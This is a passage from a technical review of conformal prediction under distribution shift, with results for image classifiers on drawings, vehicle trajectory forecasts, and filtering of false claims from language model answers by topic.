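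The table shows how several repairs affected CLIP's coverage of the drawings. Conf-OT adjusts the scores using a batch of unlabelled drawings, so that the predicted mix of classes is closer to that of the calibration set.

| Calibration | Overall coverage | Coverage of worst class | Average labels per set |
|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold, from photographs | 86.2% | 0% | 26.7 |
| Separate threshold per class, from photographs | 87.3% | 0% | 45.3 |
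| Shared thresholds for clusters of similar classes, from photographs | 83.0% | 0% | 29.6 |
| Conf-OT, with unlabelled drawings | 89.8% | 0% | 27.9 |
| Separate threshold per class, from labelled drawings | 91.1% | 75% | 39.2 |

Conf-OT could be the most misleading of these repairs in practice, because it brought overall coverage almost to the nominal level. An operator who checked only that figure would have seen no problem. Class-conditional calibration on photographs failed because its thresholds had little relation to those needed for the drawings (rank correlation at most 0.20).

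Only labelled drawings raised coverage in the worst class. The remaining shortfall may be due to chance, because even if true coverage were 90% in all 1,000 classes, measured coverage in the worst class would typically be about 74%.

Setting a threshold for each class requires many labelled drawings, however. With five or fewer per class, every prediction set contains all 1,000 classes. With ten, the thresholds are finite but vary so much that about one class in 1,000 would have true coverage below 50%. In the experiment, the lowest coverage of any class was 41% to 46% with ten drawings per class and 50% to 55% with 15, which requires 15,000 labelled drawings in total.

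Raising the nominal level to 99.9% did not solve the problem either. CLIP's sets then contained an average of 453 labels, but coverage in the worst class was still only 31%.

An operator could instead act only on small prediction sets. With a limit of five labels, 47% of the drawings qualified using CLIP, with 88% coverage, and 74% using SigLIP, with 90% coverage. Conformal prediction does not guarantee these coverage figures, because selecting by set size changes the population. A person would also still have to identify many of the hardest drawings.

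Larger models were more accurate but had about the same share of failing classes. The largest SigLIP model identified 73% of the drawings correctly and the smallest 66%, while 11% and 10% of their classes, respectively, were below the floor. Across six models with different training data, the share ranged from 10% to 15%. DFN had the highest share, although it was the second most accurate of the six on photographs.

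Larger SigLIP models did have higher overall coverage under a different shift. On ImageNet-A, which contains photographs selected to be difficult for classifiers, coverage rose from 74% with the smallest model to 88% with the largest. Better overall coverage under one shift is therefore poor evidence that coverage of the worst classes will improve under another.

Bozorgtabar, Mahapatra and colleagues (2026) report in *LATA* that coverage in medical vision-language models is also often uneven between classes, especially when examples are few or some classes are much more common than others.

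### Driving manoeuvres

A self-driving car has to predict where other vehicles will be in several seconds. Long, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested conformal prediction on this task in *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, using 49,787 recorded paths from nuScenes, a dataset that includes driving in Boston and Singapore. They predicted each vehicle's position by assuming it would keep its current speed and direction for six seconds. The score was the distance between the predicted and actual positions, so each prediction set was a circle around the predicted position.

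With calibration and test paths drawn at random from the whole dataset, the circles had a radius of 24.0 metres and coverage was 90.1%. When the researchers instead calibrated on vehicles driving straight and tested on vehicles that turned, the radius shrank to 20.3 metres and coverage fell to 66.9%. Covering 90% of the turning vehicles would require a radius of 29.7 metres.

The manoeuvre mattered far more than the city. The distance that covered 90% of vehicles was 23.9 metres in one city and 23.7 in the other.

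Much of the coverage loss on turns occurs because the predictor extends every path in a straight line. A model trained on maps and past driving might anticipate many turns and lose less coverage. The experiment is also extreme because a real calibration set would normally include some turning vehicles.

Long and colleagues restored coverage to 90.5% by using roughly the 95% quantile of the calibration scores instead of the 90% quantile and adding 5 metres, which gave a radius of 30.2 metres. The user has to choose both adjustments from outside knowledge of the shift, because the calibration data contain no turns. Calibrating on turning vehicles would avoid this guesswork, but the car could apply a separate threshold for turns only if it could detect that another vehicle was about to turn.

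Shu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-aware Uncertainty Quantification for Trajectory Prediction with Statistical Guarantees*, used GameFormer, a learned predictor that proposes several paths for each road user. They calibrated it separately for four kinds of situation in nuPlan, a dataset of more than 1,300 hours of driving. A prediction counted as a hit if the actual path stayed within the region around at least one of the proposed paths at every step of the eight-second forecast. The area in the table is the average for one proposed path at one time step.

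| Situation | Coverage at a nominal 80% | At 90% | At 95% | Average area at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lane change | 82.7% | 88.3% | 93.7% | 233 m² |
| Intersection | 83.0% | 91.6% | 95.8% | 691 m² |
| "Roundabout" | 84.8% | 92.8% | 96.5% | 118 m² |
| Normal driving | 91.1% | 96.9% | 99.0% | 96 m² |

Coverage for lane changes was slightly below the nominal levels of 90% and 95%. The paper does not give the number of test cases, so the shortfall could be due to chance. It could also arise because the method measures forward and sideways errors separately, each against whichever proposed path fits best, whereas the test requires a single path to fit in both directions.

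The "roundabout" figures may not apply to roundabouts. Shu and colleagues built this group from cases that nuPlan labels as pick-up and drop-off areas.

Separate calibration kept coverage near or above the nominal level, but the regions at intersections were about seven times as large as in normal driving. A planner avoiding the regions around every proposed path would often have little room left. The study did not test a single threshold for all four situations, so it does not measure how far coverage at intersections would fall without separate calibration, though the difference in area suggests that the fall could be large.

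Neither driving study measures coverage in near-collisions. Most turns and lane changes are uneventful, so results for these manoeuvres may not apply to near-collisions. Coverage also does not reflect the direction of an error. A vehicle that ends up 30 metres from its predicted position counts as a miss whether it has moved towards the car or away from it.

### Topics and context in language models

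Conformal prediction can sort the prompts that people send to a chatbot, as in the safety classifiers and prompt monitors described earlier. It can also remove false statements from a language model's answers, which is known as conformal factuality. In *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models*, Rubashevskii, Piatrashyn and colleagues (2026) tested a version with four steps.

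1. Divide each of N calibration answers into separate factual claims, and give every claim an uncertainty score based on the model's own probabilities.
2. Check the claims, and record the lowest uncertainty score of any false claim in each answer. A filter set below that score would remove every false claim from the answer.
3. Take the k-th largest of these N recorded scores as the cut-off, where k = ⌈(N+1)(1 − α)⌉.
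4. In a new answer, keep only the claims whose uncertainty is no higher than the cut-off.

If the answers are exchangeable, the probability that a new filtered answer contains no false claim is at least 1 − α. Coverage here is the share of filtered answers that contain no false claim. An answer with no claims left counts as covered, so high coverage does not mean the answers are useful.

The researchers generated 300 answers on each of eight topics and calibrated on all topics together, with a target coverage of 80%. They compared a single cut-off with an adaptive method that uses the wording of each prompt to estimate how strict the filter should be. The table gives average coverage over 100 random splits for two models, Mistral 7B from 2023 and Gemma 3 12B from 2025.

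| Topic | Mistral, single cut-off | Mistral, adaptive | Gemma, single cut-off | Gemma, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inventions | 86% | 81% | 86% | 80% |
| Biographies | 81% | 80% | 75% | 80% |
| Artworks | 75% | 81% | 65% | 81% |
| Books | 84% | 81% | 86% | 81% |
| Cities | 79% | 80% | 86% | 81% |
| Movies | 84% | 79% | 88% | 80% |
| Landmarks | 73% | 79% | 80% | 79% |
| Events | 78% | 82% | 74% | 78% |

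With a single cut-off, Gemma's filtered answers contained at least one false claim 35% of the time for artworks, compared with 12% for movies. The gap is far too large to be chance, since the standard error for 300 answers is only two or three percentage points. The weakest topic also depended on the model, so good coverage on a topic with one model does not guarantee good coverage with another. Landmarks had the lowest coverage with Mistral but were almost exactly on target with Gemma.

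The adaptive method brought coverage for every topic to within about two points of the target without using topic labels. It guarantees only overall coverage, and its results varied more from split to split. Separate cut-offs for each topic came slightly closer to the target, but they require the user to know the topic of every prompt.

To reach even 80% coverage with a single cut-off, the filter removed about 82% of Mistral's true claims and 81% of Gemma's, leaving an average of fewer than five claims per answer. The adaptive method removed about as many true claims overall, but spread the removals differently across topics. For Gemma's answers about artworks, the share of all claims removed rose from 81% to 89%.

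These coverage figures also rely on GPT-4o, another language model, to decide which claims were true. Rubashevskii and colleagues compared its decisions with human judgements on only 40 claims and found good but imperfect agreement, so the true coverage may differ somewhat from the figures in the table.

None of the eight topics is hazardous, but the same study included medical questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models. The researchers calibrated Llama 2 7B, a model from 2023, on 16 subjects together. With a single threshold, coverage was too high for professional medicine and too low for clinical knowledge. They plotted these results but gave no exact figures. The adaptive method brought both subjects closer to the target.

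Overall results on the same exam cannot reveal such differences. Long and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B, a 2024 model, on all 57 MMLU subjects and reported 90.1% coverage overall, at a nominal level of 90%, but no figures by subject.

All these language models are small by current standards, with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Mistral and Gemma had different weak topics, and newer and larger models could have different ones again.

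The text that accompanies a question can also affect coverage. *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (Hu and Su, 2026) tested four open-weight models from 2024 (Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B-v0.3 and Gemma-2-9B). It found that unanimous wrong answers from simulated peers reduced coverage from 90% to 74% overall, and from 87% to 47% in a group of low-confidence questions.
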